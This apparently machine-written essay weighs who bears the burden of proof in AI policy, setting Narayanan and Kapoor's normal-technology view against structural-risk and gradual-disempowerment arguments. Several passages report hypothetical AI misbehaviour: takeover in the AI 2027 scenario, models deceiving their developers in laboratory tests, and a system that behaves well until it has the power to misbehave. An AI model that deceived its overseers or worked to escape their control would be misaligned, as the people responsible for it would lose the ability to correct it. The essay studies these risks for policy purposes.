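# Burden of proof in the dispute between AI-as-normal-technology authors and structural-risk theorists

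## The dispute, the people in it and the terms it uses

In debates about whether to restrict artificial intelligence (AI), the side with the burden of proof has to make its case. Researchers who study AI's effects on society disagree about which side that should be. One group regards AI as a powerful but normal technology and wants strong evidence of harm before governments restrict it. Another group, the structural-risk theorists, traces the danger of AI to competition, incentives and institutions. Some of them think people could slowly lose influence over their economies and governments without any single identifiable failure. If they are right, a government that waits to observe the harm may act too late.

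Suppose a parliament is considering a bill to limit how far public agencies may let AI systems make decisions such as who gets a disability benefit, which firms the tax office audits, and where a city sends its building inspectors. Should the bill pass when nobody in the country has yet recorded any harm from the practice?

In November 2025 two leading normal-technology authors, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, signed a joint statement with a group of forecasters who expect AI to transform the world within a decade or so. They all agreed in the statement, Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, that current AI systems should not have autonomous control over government decision-making. A bill that banned only full autonomy would therefore probably meet little resistance from either side. Partial autonomy is harder to settle, as when an official still signs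 every decision but an AI system drafts the assessment and the official reads a little less of it each year.

A normal-technology author would probably be wary of a broad limit on such cases. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) ask governments to strike "a fine balance". Their example of moving too fast is a New York City chatbot that told businesses to break the law. But they also warn that if agencies move too slowly, basic government functions may end up with private companies, which are less accountable. They would also worry that a law recognising only two kinds of decision, fully automated and not, would discourage agencies from trying the many forms of supervision in between.

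A structural theorist would be more likely to support the bill. Each agency that delegates may be acting sensibly, given its budget and backlog, but the theorist worries about the combined effect. After enough of these choices, the officials who could have taken the work back have retired or lost the skill, and the state no longer depends on them very much. An auditor could review every agency's files throughout this process and find no harm. The structural theorist therefore learns little from a clean record, while the normal-technology author sees it as a reason to hold off on the bill.

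### Burden, standard and default

People who argue about cases like this one often confuse three questions that courts keep separate: who must make the case, how much evidence is enough, and what happens by default. In a criminal trial, the prosecution has the burden of proof, meaning that it must make the case. It must do so beyond reasonable doubt, which is the standard of evidence, or how much evidence, and of what kind, meets the burden. If it fails, the accused goes free, which is the default, or the outcome that stands when neither side has made its case.

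A civil claim for damages changes only the standard of proof. The claimant still carries the burden, and the claim still fails by default, but the claimant usually has to show only that it is more likely true than not. Two people can therefore agree on who must make the case and look at the same evidence, yet reach opposite verdicts if they apply different standards. The default can also change. Before a trial over whether a developer may knock down an old building, a judge can order the developer to leave it standing until judgment, because a demolition can't be undone. The order doesn't change who must prove what at the trial.

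Someone who opposes the delegation bill because "there is no evidence of harm" could mean that the bill's supporters must bring the evidence, that the argument about incentives they have brought is the wrong kind of evidence, or that agencies should keep delegating while everybody looks for more. A reply to one of these points may not address the others at all.

Structural-risk theorists can also take more than one position. They could accept the burden of proof and dispute only the standard of proof, arguing that a well-supported mechanism should count as evidence before anyone has observed its result. Or they could try to shift the burden, so that an agency would have to show, before handing a decision to an AI system, that it can take the decision back. The second position demands much more of the agency, and someone could easily accept the first without it.

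The comparison with courts is limited because courts have a settled default, acquittal, and AI policy does not. Leaving agencies free to delegate and making them wait both have consequences, so a large part of the dispute is about which should be the default. A parliament can also reopen the question next year far more easily than a court can reopen a verdict, though that is less reassuring if the change can no longer be reversed by then.

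### The normal-technology authors

Narayanan and Kapoor, both computer scientists at Princeton when they published the essay in April 2025, use "normal" broadly enough to include electricity and the internet. They call AI "normal technology" as a description of AI today, a prediction about its foreseeable future and a prescription for how to treat it. They expect AI to transform the economy, but over decades, with people and organisations remaining in control. They decline to forecast beyond that, arguing that at the dawn of the Industrial Revolution it would have been useful to think about what an industrial world might look like but futile to try to predict computers.

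Narayanan and Kapoor reject the label "AI skeptics". In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they point out that the second sentence of their original essay compares AI to electricity, and that their expectations for AI's effect on labour are towards the aggressive end of the range among economists who study the subject. Their view also does not require AI progress to stall. Some readers came round to it after OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed them, but Narayanan and Kapoor told them they had probably misunderstood the thesis, which is about the long chain of steps between a more capable model and a changed society. Those steps take time however good the model is, and people can intervene at many of them.

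On this view, "normal" can include serious harm. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, the journalist Derek Thompson (2026), writing as an outsider, lists financial bubbles, powerful monopolies, lost jobs, and an early period of dangerous products before regulators catch up.

The policy implication is that anyone who wants to restrict people's freedom to build or use AI must give them a justification they could not reasonably reject. Meanwhile, governments should invest in resilience, meaning a society's capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. The delegation bill is an awkward test of the justification requirement because it would restrict the state's own conduct more than anybody's liberty. A licence requirement for private developers would be a much clearer test.

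### The structural theorists

The structural side takes its name from *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019), an article by the political scientists Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe. At the time, most analysts sorted AI risks into misuse, where a person uses a system to do harm, and accidents, where a system behaves in ways nobody intended. Zwetsloot and Dafoe objected that both categories draw attention to the last step in a causal chain, and they proposed adding a structural perspective. A structural risk, in their sense, comes from the way a technology changes people's environment and incentives, or from the way existing incentives shape how people build and use the technology.

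Zwetsloot and Dafoe use the European railway system before the First World War as a historical example of a structural cause. On one prominent account, interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, which helped to turn a crisis into a general war. The trains ran as intended and nobody misused them. Historians still dispute how much the railways mattered, as Zwetsloot and Dafoe acknowledge, so the example illustrates what a structural cause would look like but is only weak evidence of how common such causes are.

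As a working test, a risk is structural if changing any one person's behaviour would leave the level of danger about the same. Misuse and accidents differ because a change in one person's behaviour, such as a criminal being deterred or an engineer taking more care, could have greatly reduced the chance of harm. Zwetsloot and Dafoe suggest that after an avalanche, it may be more useful to ask how the slope got so steep than what set it off. In a comment on the forum post *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, the safety researcher Rohin Shah similarly explains "structural" as meaning that the problem lay in the structure and that no specific person or organisation was in the wrong.

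Real cases can fit more than one category of risk. In 2018 an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian, and early commentary blamed its vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim in time for emergency braking to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the emergency brake off. They feared that an oversensitive system would make the car look worse than its competitors, and they were under pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the unit. Zwetsloot and Dafoe use the crash to show how incentives can contribute to harm, but it was clearly an accident too, and many people would say that someone was in the wrong. The forum post *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* concedes that the category has vague boundaries if "structural risk" means any risk in which structural causes are especially important.

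This vagueness affects the burden of proof. Investigators could establish what happened to the Uber car from records of a single event, but no single investigation can confirm that the danger would have been much the same with different engineers or a different company, because that is a claim about a whole industry.

The 2019 article dealt with nuclear deterrence, cyber conflict, monopoly, job displacement and privacy. A later idea, gradual disempowerment, made the present dispute sharper. It is a slow and possibly permanent loss of human influence as AI replaces people in the economy, culture and government. David Duvenaud and Raymond Douglas are among the researchers who developed the argument.

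The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh draws a related distinction in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) between decisive and accumulative routes to existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or an unrecoverable decline in humanity's potential. On the decisive route, an abrupt, large-scale event causes the catastrophe, typically through an AI system that has escaped control. On the accumulative route, smaller disruptions such as disinformation, cyberattacks, mass surveillance and the displacement of workers build up and interact. They weaken society's capacity to recover until some trigger, perhaps a modest one, causes an irreversible collapse.

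Accumulative risk and gradual disempowerment are easy to confuse. Kasirzadeh's accumulative risk ends in a triggering event and a collapse that everyone would notice, though too late. Gradual disempowerment needs no collapse and could happen while the economy keeps growing. Kasirzadeh also leaves open where the critical thresholds lie, and without an estimate of them a government cannot tell how many more small disruptions it can safely tolerate.

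The two sides worry about similar harms. Narayanan and Kapoor list inequality, concentration of power, democratic backsliding and the erosion of social trust among the risks that matter most if AI is normal technology. They say their shift in emphasis from decisive to accumulative risk roughly follows Kasirzadeh's distinction between the two. But they think Kasirzadeh relies too much on hostile actors such as cyberattackers, whereas their own concern is "the current path of capitalism", which is also a structural concern. They disagree with the structural theorists about permanence, since they consider such harms extremely serious but unlikely to be existential.

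### Those who expect a sudden takeover

Narayanan and Kapoor wrote mainly against a different view, that AI will soon become superintelligent, far exceeding human abilities, and may escape control. The best-known recent statement of this view is *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and others, in which AI systems automate AI research and, in one ending, take over. These are the forecasters who signed the joint statement. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project's reply to the normal-technology essay, they expected AI to enter a loop of self-improvement within two to ten years.

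Someone can hold both this view and the structural one, but different evidence bears on each. To assess the risk of a sudden takeover, one would ask whether AI can automate AI research, how far capabilities would then jump, and whether developers could keep control of the resulting systems. To assess the risk of a slow loss of influence, one would look at who actually makes decisions in firms and agencies, how much governments still depend on their citizens' work and taxes, and whether institutions that have delegated a task can take it back.

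Slow diffusion, meaning the slow spread of a technology into actual use, shows the difference most clearly. It is central to the normal-technology case and counts against a sudden transformation. It counts much less against gradual disempowerment, which could happen over the same decades of piecemeal adoption. Slow adoption would give people more time to react, but that would help only if they recognised a problem. Conversely, a laboratory test in which a model deceives its developers may alarm someone who fears a takeover, but it adds little to an argument about competition between firms.

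The joint statement has the same imbalance. Narayanan and Kapoor accept in it that their view will have failed if "strong AGI" (systems that can do virtually everything humans can do, at least as well) arrives and goes into use within the next decade. The signatories did not agree on a comparable test for the slow route.

### The evidence dilemma

Both sides have to work with evidence that arrives late. The second edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls the resulting problem for governments the "evidence dilemma". AI capabilities change quickly, while researchers need time to collect and assess evidence about their effects on society. Policymakers who act early may adopt measures that prove needless, ineffective or harmful, and such measures can become entrenched. If they wait for conclusive evidence, they may leave society exposed, and their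 measures may no longer work by the time they adopt them.

A rule becomes entrenched as agencies, budgets and compliance departments grow up around it, and it may outlast the reasons for it. This complicates the usual view that the cautious choice is the one a government can undo. Normal-technology authors can therefore appeal to irreversibility too, though a bad rule is usually easier to repeal than a lost capacity is to rebuild.

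The dilemma is more serious for some risks than for others. Bengio and colleagues find robust empirical evidence for some, including harms from AI-generated media. For others, particularly those that depend on future capabilities, researchers rely on modelling exercises, controlled laboratory studies and theoretical argument. The case for gradual disempowerment also rests largely on theoretical argument, so a government that counts only recorded harm will give it almost no weight.

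People from both sides worked on the report. Kapoor, Kasirzadeh, Douglas and Duvenaud belonged to its writing group, and Narayanan was a senior adviser. Its text does not necessarily represent the views of any of them, but the dilemma at least gives them a shared description of the problem. Bengio and colleagues make no specific policy recommendations, so the parliament with the delegation bill would still have to judge how likely each mistake is, how much harm it would do, and which one it could recover from.

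## The normal-technology case for demanding stronger evidence before restricting AI

Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict AI. In a footnote to *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they call the burden of evidence "asymmetric". People who want to limit freedom because the risk is high must justify their estimate, but a low estimate needs the same justification only if someone uses it to argue for restrictions.

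In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) accept that precaution, meaning restriction before anyone has demonstrated the harm, is sometimes warranted. But they ask for a stronger justification for it, especially if a less restrictive measure could deal with the same risk. Meanwhile, they want governments to adopt measures that leave people free to build and use AI, such as better security for hospitals and power grids.

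The investor Marc Andreessen goes much further than Narayanan and Kapoor in opposing restrictions on AI. His argument, as laid out in *Why They Disagree* (2025), a paper that breaks public arguments about AI risk into premises and conclusions, is that extraordinary claims require extraordinary proof, that nobody can test the claim that AI will destroy humanity, and that the claim is therefore unfounded speculation. Narayanan and Kapoor, by contrast, want governments to fund research on the question. They also accept a good deal of regulation. According to a review of their work in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, they object only to safety laws they consider overly aggressive, such as the California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. They do not object in principle to laws on deepfakes or job losses.

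### Speculative risks

In early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The asteroid was either on course to hit or it wasn't, and the 2% reflected the limits of their measurements. Further measurements settled the matter. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast this with an analyst's estimate of a 10% risk of nuclear war in the next decade. More research won't settle that question, because the answer depends largely on how an unknowable future unfolds. They call a risk speculative if, as with the asteroid, its true size may be zero and research could reveal whether it is. The risk of nuclear war is uncertain but not speculative in this sense.

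Narayanan and Kapoor put catastrophic misalignment in this category. Here an AI system acts against its developers' or users' intentions, with disastrous results. In one thought experiment, an AI system with the goal of making paperclips seizes the world's resources to make as many as it can. Narayanan and Kapoor think organisations don't adopt technology in a way that would allow this. They argue that an AI system would have to do minor jobs reliably before anyone trusted it with important ones, and nobody would trust a robot that stole paperclips because its owner wanted them quickly. A more capable system might still behave well until it had enough power to misbehave. They acknowledge that researchers have observed some deception in leading models, but they regard it as an engineering problem in which defenders have advantages, such as being able to examine the system's internals.

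The AI Futures Project calls the distinction incoherent. Forecasters also disagree widely about nuclear war. On the forecasting site Metaculus, a quarter of them put the chance of one before 2050 at 16% or less, and another quarter put it at 40% or more. Someone who knew the whole future would put either risk at 0% or 100%. *ai is not normal technology*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, adds that AI risk is more like nuclear war than like the asteroid, because it depends on billions of decisions about how to deploy AI, and no single measurement could reveal their outcomes.

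These critics are at least partly right. Research could probably show whether a given training method produces deceptive systems. But the uncertainty about whether a company would release such a system anyway, because a competitor was about to, is closer to the nuclear case. Many routes to an AI catastrophe involve both kinds of uncertainty, so they don't fit neatly into the category.

It also matters whether the research will finish in time. YR4 was an easy case because astronomers had their answer about seven years before the possible impact. The AI Futures Project gives the start of the COVID-19 pandemic as a harder case. In early March 2020, some people still considered a global pandemic too speculative to worry about because it required unproven assumptions, such as that the virus would spread as well in other countries as it had in China. That assumption could not be proven until the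 virus had spread.

The AI Futures Project concludes that Narayanan and Kapoor are asking policymakers to treat deep uncertainty as if it were safety. That is a little unfair, because they do want governments to prepare. They argue that stronger cybersecurity and better-protected infrastructure would help against both misaligned AI and criminals. The COVID example is a stronger objection to delaying restrictions specifically, since some useful early measures against an epidemic are restrictions.

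### Why they distrust risk probabilities

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that nobody has a sound method for estimating the probability of an AI catastrophe. If a government knew the size of the risk, it could avoid the argument about categories by multiplying the probability of each outcome by how good or bad the outcome was, adding up the results for each policy, and choosing the best. With billions of lives at stake, even a 1% chance of catastrophe could then justify stopping AI development altogether, but that justification would depend on how the 1% was estimated.

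Most risk estimates are inductive, meaning they come from a record of similar events. An insurer estimates a driver's chance of an accident from the records of similar drivers, who form the reference class. Human extinction caused by AI has no such class. Researchers have tried using animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and accidents with mass deaths, but none of these helps estimate how likely people are to build a superintelligent AI system or lose control of it.

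An estimate can also be deductive, meaning it is derived from a reliable model. Astronomers can estimate the probability of asteroid impacts far larger than any they have observed, because they have seen thousands of small ones and can model how frequency changes with size. With AI, the unknowns are technological progress and the quality of government, and nobody has a comparable model of either.

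That leaves the forecasters' own judgement, which varies widely. In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a months-long tournament in which AI experts and practised forecasters tried to persuade each other. The median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median forecaster put it at 0.38%. A quarter of the AI experts said 12% or more, while a quarter of the forecasters gave figures too close to zero to make out on the chart. Few participants changed their minds.

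Narayanan and Kapoor use a thought experiment to argue that policymakers can't rely on track records to decide whose forecasts of rare events to trust. Two forecasters know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a figure below 1%. That forecaster overstates the risk of a one-in-a-million event ten-thousandfold, yet this hardly affects their score. Suppose the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and call the 1% floor ε. Only a fraction ε of events fall below the floor, and on each of those the cautious forecaster loses about ε in expected score under the common logarithmic scoring rule. The average loss per forecast is therefore about ε². Chance variation in the average of N scores is about √(0.1/N), so the loss becomes detectable only when N is on the order of 1/ε⁴, or a hundred million forecasts.

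The number is that large partly because the two forecasters in the example answer different questions. If they answered the same ones, most of the luck would cancel out, and under otherwise the same assumptions they would need roughly 100,000 questions, about 1,000 of them on events with a true chance below 1%. Exaggerated tail risks would then be very hard to detect, but not impossible. Narayanan and Kapoor's stronger point about track records is that skill may not carry over from one subject to another. An excellent record on elections, for example, would be little reason to believe a forecaster who announced that aliens would land within a year.

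In *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, Molly Hickman (2024), who was working for Metaculus at the time, argues that AI-as-normal-technology authors give up on numbers too easily, and that people can usefully put probabilities on events without a clear reference class. On 15 December 2021, the Metaculus community put the chance that Russia would invade Ukrainian territory before 2023 at 34%. The figure was 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February, two days after Al Jazeera published an article headlined "No, Russia Will Not Invade Ukraine". The invasion began on 24 February.

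The Ukraine forecasts were useful, but the forecasters could revise them as news came in and learned the answer within three months. Nobody can check an estimate of extinction by 2100 that way. The example therefore supports short-range forecasts about AI, which Narayanan and Kapoor already accept. They don't object to forecasting AI's capabilities and economic effects, and they see a role for such forecasts in lower-stakes policies, such as preparing for economic disruption.

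### What a state may restrict, and on what grounds

Even without a reliable estimate of the risk, a government could restrict AI because many experts are worried. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that this would be illegitimate, because a liberal state should not limit people's freedom based on "controversial beliefs that reasonable people can ...".

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Liberalism* (1996) traces the presumption behind this through John Locke and John Stuart Mill, who placed the burden of proof on "those who are against liberty". A companion entry that Narayanan and Kapoor cite, *Public Justification*, gives a modern version, in which a coercive law is justified if and only if each member of the public has sufficient reason to endorse it. Philosophers ask what people would have reason to accept if they were better informed and reasoned well, not whether everybody agrees in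 practice. The encyclopedia's entry on *Public Reason* places the idea between consent and truth. On some accounts, different people can accept the same law for different reasons.

The principle seems too strong if taken strictly, because it gives every reasonable person something close to a veto over new laws but doesn't require anyone to endorse the absence of a law. Reasonable people disagree about minimum wages and drug laws, but few of them conclude that the laws they dislike are illegitimate. Narayanan and Kapoor use a looser form, which asks policymakers to try to avoid restrictions that people could reasonably reject, and to prefer policies that would do no harm if the assumptions behind them proved wrong.

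They also claim some empirical support. In their experience, many of the scholars and advocates who opposed the 2024 California bill did so because they thought the government was exceeding its authority on the basis of unconvincing arguments. This is some evidence that poorly justified restrictions provoke resistance, which governments should take into account. It doesn't show that the bill was illegitimate, since people also resist well-justified laws.

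Critics can object that people exposed to a risk haven't consented to it either, and ask why a developer's freedom to create a danger should need less justification than other people's protection from it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) argues for global enforcement on the grounds that anyone building superintelligence, anywhere, "would threaten everyone". *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026), a paper on the evolutionary value of intelligence, uses the precautionary principle to reverse the burden of proof, so that people who want to develop artificial general intelligence would have to show that the risks are manageable.

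Liberals also disagree about what freedom is. In the republican tradition, people are unfree if they are subject to someone else's arbitrary power, even if that person never uses it against them. An agency or company whose AI systems decided who got a loan or a benefit, with no means of appeal, could make people less free before it had harmed any of them. On that view, the state could restrict the agency or company to protect liberty.

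A normal-technology author can reasonably reply that the dangers in this dispute may not exist. Few liberals deny that the state may stop people from seriously harming others, so a demonstrated danger can justify a restriction. But if the mere possibility of harm were enough, anyone who could imagine a catastrophe could block a new technology. The restriction would also expose people to risks they hadn't agreed to, such as going without a medical or defensive tool. Consent can't settle who has the burden of proof if both choices impose something on people without asking them.

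This reply works best against a ban on building advanced AI, which would burden a great many people. It is less convincing against a rule that protects many people and burdens a few companies slightly. It hardly applies to the delegation bill, which would restrict the state's own agencies.

### Whether restrictions would make things worse

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that some restrictions would increase the danger. They mainly mean policies that limit who can obtain powerful AI, which they call nonproliferation. Examples include licences to build models, export controls, and bans on open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download.

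If restrictions left fewer suppliers of AI models, more businesses and public services would depend on the same few models, and an attacker who found a flaw in one could exploit it everywhere. Worms spread widely in the 2000s because so many computers ran Microsoft Windows. Only researchers inside a few companies would have the deep access that safety work needs. Defenders could lose useful tools while determined attackers trained their own. As training became cheaper, governments would need increasingly intrusive measures to keep the restrictions working. A country that had relied on them could suddenly lose its main protection if someone leaked a model or found a cheaper way to train one.

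Narayanan and Kapoor concede that much of this argument reverses if superintelligence is coming and will be hard to control. Governments could watch a handful of developers more easily than thousands, and the open releases that make a society more resilient against ordinary misuse might make an uncontrollable system impossible to contain. They call the tension "inescapable" and doubt that a compromise would work.

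The argument about concentrated power also applies more strongly to some restrictions than to others. A licensing scheme could leave only a few companies with the most capable systems. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a halt for every developer, so no company would gain that advantage. But somebody would have to enforce the halt worldwide and stop certain kinds of research, and the paper concedes that restricting research is "normally a bad idea". A critic of such a plan would have more reason to worry about the enforcers' power than about the companies'.

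This argument is also a prediction. A reader commenting on the 2024 essay asked how Narayanan and Kapoor could be confident that restricting AI was likely to increase existential risk if forecasts of that risk were so unreliable. The Windows worms are only a partial answer. They show that dependence on one supplier can be harmful, but not whether that harm would outweigh the benefit of keeping a dangerous model scarce.

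### A scale for government interventions

The exchange with Derek Thompson in May 2026 forced Narayanan and Kapoor to be more precise about which restrictions they meant. Thompson admired their essay and found it consistent with the economic evidence so far. But he thought AI's risks were abnormal because models acquire capabilities that even their developers did not foresee. He thought this could compel governments to adopt "extraordinary regulations" to keep dangerous products off the market.

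Narayanan and Kapoor replied that they make different arguments about jobs and about misuse. Slow adoption explains why jobs and productivity change gradually, but it doesn't protect against misuse, because an attacker doesn't have to reorganise a company before doing harm. Their argument about misuse relies on the balance between attackers and defenders, and on society's capacity to improve its defences. They also thought Thompson had left "extraordinary" undefined, so they proposed a scale.

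An intervention is more extraordinary on this scale if it is precautionary, if it restricts people who are not directly responsible for the harm (such as a company whose model a criminal misuses), or if it bypasses normal governance (for instance, through an emergency declaration or an executive order). The more of these features it has, the stronger the justification it needs, so no single standard of evidence applies to all AI policy.

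Testing before release needs relatively little evidence to justify it. When Narayanan and Kapoor wrote, there were rumours of an executive order under which AI companies would volunteer their models for evaluation. Such an order would be precautionary and would come from the president alone, but a company could refuse to take part. The tests might also give defenders time to prepare for a new capability.

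Narayanan and Kapoor describe US export controls on AI chips as "a modest intervention" because countries routinely restrict sensitive exports. It looks less modest by their own criteria. As a defence against misuse, the controls anticipate harm that has mostly not happened, and they burden chipmakers and customers who may have done nothing wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor seem to be counting familiarity in the controls' favour, although it isn't one of the three features. They also doubt that the controls do much to keep dangerous capabilities scarce, since they estimate that publicly available models trail the best ones by a few months at most.

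A requirement to get government approval for every new model would rank much higher. It would restrict all developers because of what some users might do, before those users had done it. If a president imposed it by emergency order, it would have all three features. If a legislature passed the same rule after a full debate, developers would be no freer, but the rule would rank lower because the scale measures accountability as well as liberty.

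The delegation bill does rather well by this measure. It is precautionary, but it restricts the same agencies that would make the harmful decisions, and it would go through parliament in the normal way. Its supporters therefore need more justification than a bare worry, but much less than supporters of a licensing regime need.

Narayanan and Kapoor also fear that governments' extraordinary powers would keep growing. If the first restrictions failed to contain a capability, governments would want stricter ones, and they would face the same demands with the next powerful technology. They point to the US government's attempts to restrict encryption software because it feared the software would help criminals. It imposed export controls, proposed compulsory backdoors and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released encryption software. The courts and the executive eventually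 rolled back the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. The episode illustrates well how much a precautionary rule might have held back, but it gives little support to the fear that such powers keep growing, because the government gave these up.

### Resilience and "no regret" policies

Narayanan and Kapoor's alternative is to make society better at withstanding harm. They take their framework from Gary Marchant and Yvonne Stevens, who distinguish four ways to govern a new technology. Risk analysis and precaution operate before the harm, and liability and resilience operate after it. Narayanan and Kapoor think that AI's risks are too hard to identify before people start using it, and that courts would often struggle to establish what caused an injury. Resilience, as they use the term, also includes steps a government takes before the harm to limit the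 damage afterwards.

They group the measures into four categories:

- Protecting the foundations of democracy, especially those that AI weakens, such as a free press and fair labour markets.
- Building the capacity to make policy and defences, through research funding, technical expertise in government, international cooperation, and transparency requirements for developers of high-stakes systems.
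- Direct protection, such as early warning systems, defences against known risks, incident reporting, and legal protection for researchers and whistleblowers.
- Spreading AI and control over it more widely, by encouraging competition and open model releases, giving defenders access to AI, and having several regulators instead of one.

Narayanan and Kapoor call the measures in the first three categories "no regret" policies because they would help whatever happens with AI. Better security makes a hospital safer whether the attacker has a superintelligent AI system or a stolen password. A government can pay for that improvement without knowing the probability of extinction, and people who disagree about the probability can all support it. Spreading AI more widely, however, could make a superintelligent system harder to control, so Narayanan and Kapoor would pursue it cautiously and be ready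 to change course.

"No regret" measures still have drawbacks. The money could have gone elsewhere, and some of the measures are mildly coercive. In the reply to Thompson they write that resilience imposes no costs on AI companies, yet their own list includes transparency and reporting requirements. They also recommend better screening of orders for synthetic biology. A law requiring it would restrict suppliers and their customers as a precaution, though at the point where an attacker would try to obtain materials. Resilience and restriction are therefore less distinct than they suggest, and in practice they accept fairly modest evidence for light restrictions.

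Cybersecurity is Narayanan and Kapoor's main evidence that resilience works. The internet let people create worms that did billions of dollars' worth of damage, and the successful response was to improve browsers and operating systems, issue patches faster and pay people to report flaws. For years, automated tools have been better at finding flaws than any unaided human. These tools were freely available, and defenders used them well. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that the transition was painful, and that for a time a 15-year-old could bring down leading shopping sites. Society could learn from those attacks because they were easy to notice and the websites came back. A harm that nobody noticed, or that damaged the institutions responsible for repairing it, would be a harder test of resilience.

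Resilience is also compatible with much stricter policies. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) counts resilience as part of the preparation that might one day make it safe to lift limits on AI development. Both camps could therefore fund the same hospital security programme while disagreeing about whether AI development should continue in the meantime.

Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that governments have mostly neglected resilience, the alternative to restriction. Resilience needs legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies, and the US federal government is bad at providing them. A president can more easily restrict a few companies, and Narayanan and Kapoor concede that doing so can also be "morally satisfying". When they wrote in May 2026, they had seen no concrete federal action even on measures that both camps support, such as transparency and auditing.

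Narayanan and Kapoor demand strong evidence for restricting AI partly because a less restrictive option exists, which is investing in resilience. If a government isn't going to fund resilience, a legislator may be choosing between a restriction and nothing, which makes the restriction look better than it otherwise would. Narayanan and Kapoor come close to accepting this when they warn that policymakers who don't invest in resilience will be forced into more burdensome and less effective measures.

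### Systemic harms and the trouble with confident forecasts

Narayanan and Kapoor also take slow, society-wide harm seriously. They reserve the label "speculative" for catastrophic misalignment. They think society-wide harm has plenty of precedent, such as the exploitation and harsh working conditions of the Industrial Revolution. Their remedies include stronger social safety nets and taxes on AI companies to pay for journalism and the arts. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* they regret not making it clearer that resilience is meant for diffuse risks as well as catastrophes.

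"AI as Normal Technology" offers little argument for its claim that structural harms from AI, though extremely serious, are unlikely to be existential, and it is hard to see how that claim would survive the paper's own critique of risk probabilities. There is no obvious reference class of societies that handed much of their work and decision-making to machines, and nobody has a precise model of one, so "unlikely" is a subjective probability even without a number attached.

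Hickman makes the same complaint about their position as a whole. Anyone who calls a risk negligible, or believes that restrictions would increase it, is relying on a model of the future and would do better to state that model and its numbers openly. The objection also applies to their expectation that AI will take decades to transform the economy. If the future is too uncertain for extinction forecasts, they need to explain why it isn't too uncertain for this one.

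One reply is that forecasts about the pace of adoption have more precedent than forecasts of extinction, since many general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, have spread through economies and none has caused human extinction. *ai is not normal technology* disputes whether AI belongs with those cases. In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) compare people who expect AI to transform society with people who doubt it, and conclude that the first group carries a strong argumentative burden. This gives the normal-technology side some support, but Narayanan and Kapoor also expect a transformation, only a slower one, so some of that burden is theirs.

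Their better reply is that they claim less than critics suppose. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* calls the social effects of AI over the next three to five years "anyone's guess", even if capabilities stopped improving. They explain that the core of their thesis is only that a causal chain leads from capability to impact and that people can intervene at many points along it. They consider this a very weak claim that many people already accept without saying so.

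The modest version is easier to defend but supports fewer conclusions. If nobody can predict the social effects of AI five years ahead, a government can't assume that it will have decades to respond. Even if there are places to intervene, people may not use them in time. The modest version is enough to justify no-regret policies, which don't depend on a forecast, but not to justify refusing a restriction. For that, Narayanan and Kapoor need either the prediction that restrictions would do more harm than good, which is as uncertain as the forecasts they criticise, or the principle that a state must justify its restrictions to the people it restricts. The principle is the stronger basis, particularly for opposing laws that limit what private citizens may build.

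## The structural case for acting on a mechanism before harm appears

Structural theorists think a government can be justified in acting before harm appears if it understands the process that would cause the harm and can see that process under way. An engineer who finds corrosion in a bridge cable, for example, closes the bridge before the cable snaps. But engineers have seen other cables snap, while no one has yet observed a society losing control of its future to AI. Structural theorists therefore have to support each part of their mechanism separately, and the evidence is much better for some parts than for others.

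Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues present the best-known version of the mechanism in *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They argue that gradual disempowerment could happen even if AI improves only in small steps.

### The argument, premise by premise

The argument has roughly five premises:

1. Economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they need people's labour, taxes and consent.
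2. AI can remove that need by doing the same work better or more cheaply.
3. Competition rewards firms, politicians and states that replace people, and those that hold back lose ground.
4. Losses of influence in the economy, the state and culture reinforce one another.
5. The result may be effectively irreversible.

*Gradual disempowerment*, a profile of the problem by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, also claims that AI systems may pursue an institution's goals more ruthlessly than people do. Employees who dislike making addictive content probably hold a media company back a little, but an AI system that simply followed instructions would not.

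Institutions clearly need people. Governments tax wages, firms need staff and customers, and armies need soldiers. It is harder to show that this need explains why institutions treat people well. Duvenaud argued in a 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin that Western states had treated their people well for two or three centuries "because they've needed us". The usual analogy is with states that live on oil revenue, which need their people less. But even Kulveit and colleagues treat need as only one cause, alongside voting and consumer choice. If constitutions and habits also account for much of this good treatment, people would keep a good deal of protection after they stopped being needed, though nobody has measured how much.

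AI already does some work that employers used to pay people for. The claim that it will eventually do nearly all paid work, including most decision-making, is a forecast.

The premise about competition has some support from ordinary business, where cheaper methods tend to spread, and from formal models. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, predicts that people will compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with AI alone. If these teams are more efficient but their work reflects human values less well, important work could drift away from those values even while people still hold every job. This is similar to the case of the official who signs every decision but reads less of each one.

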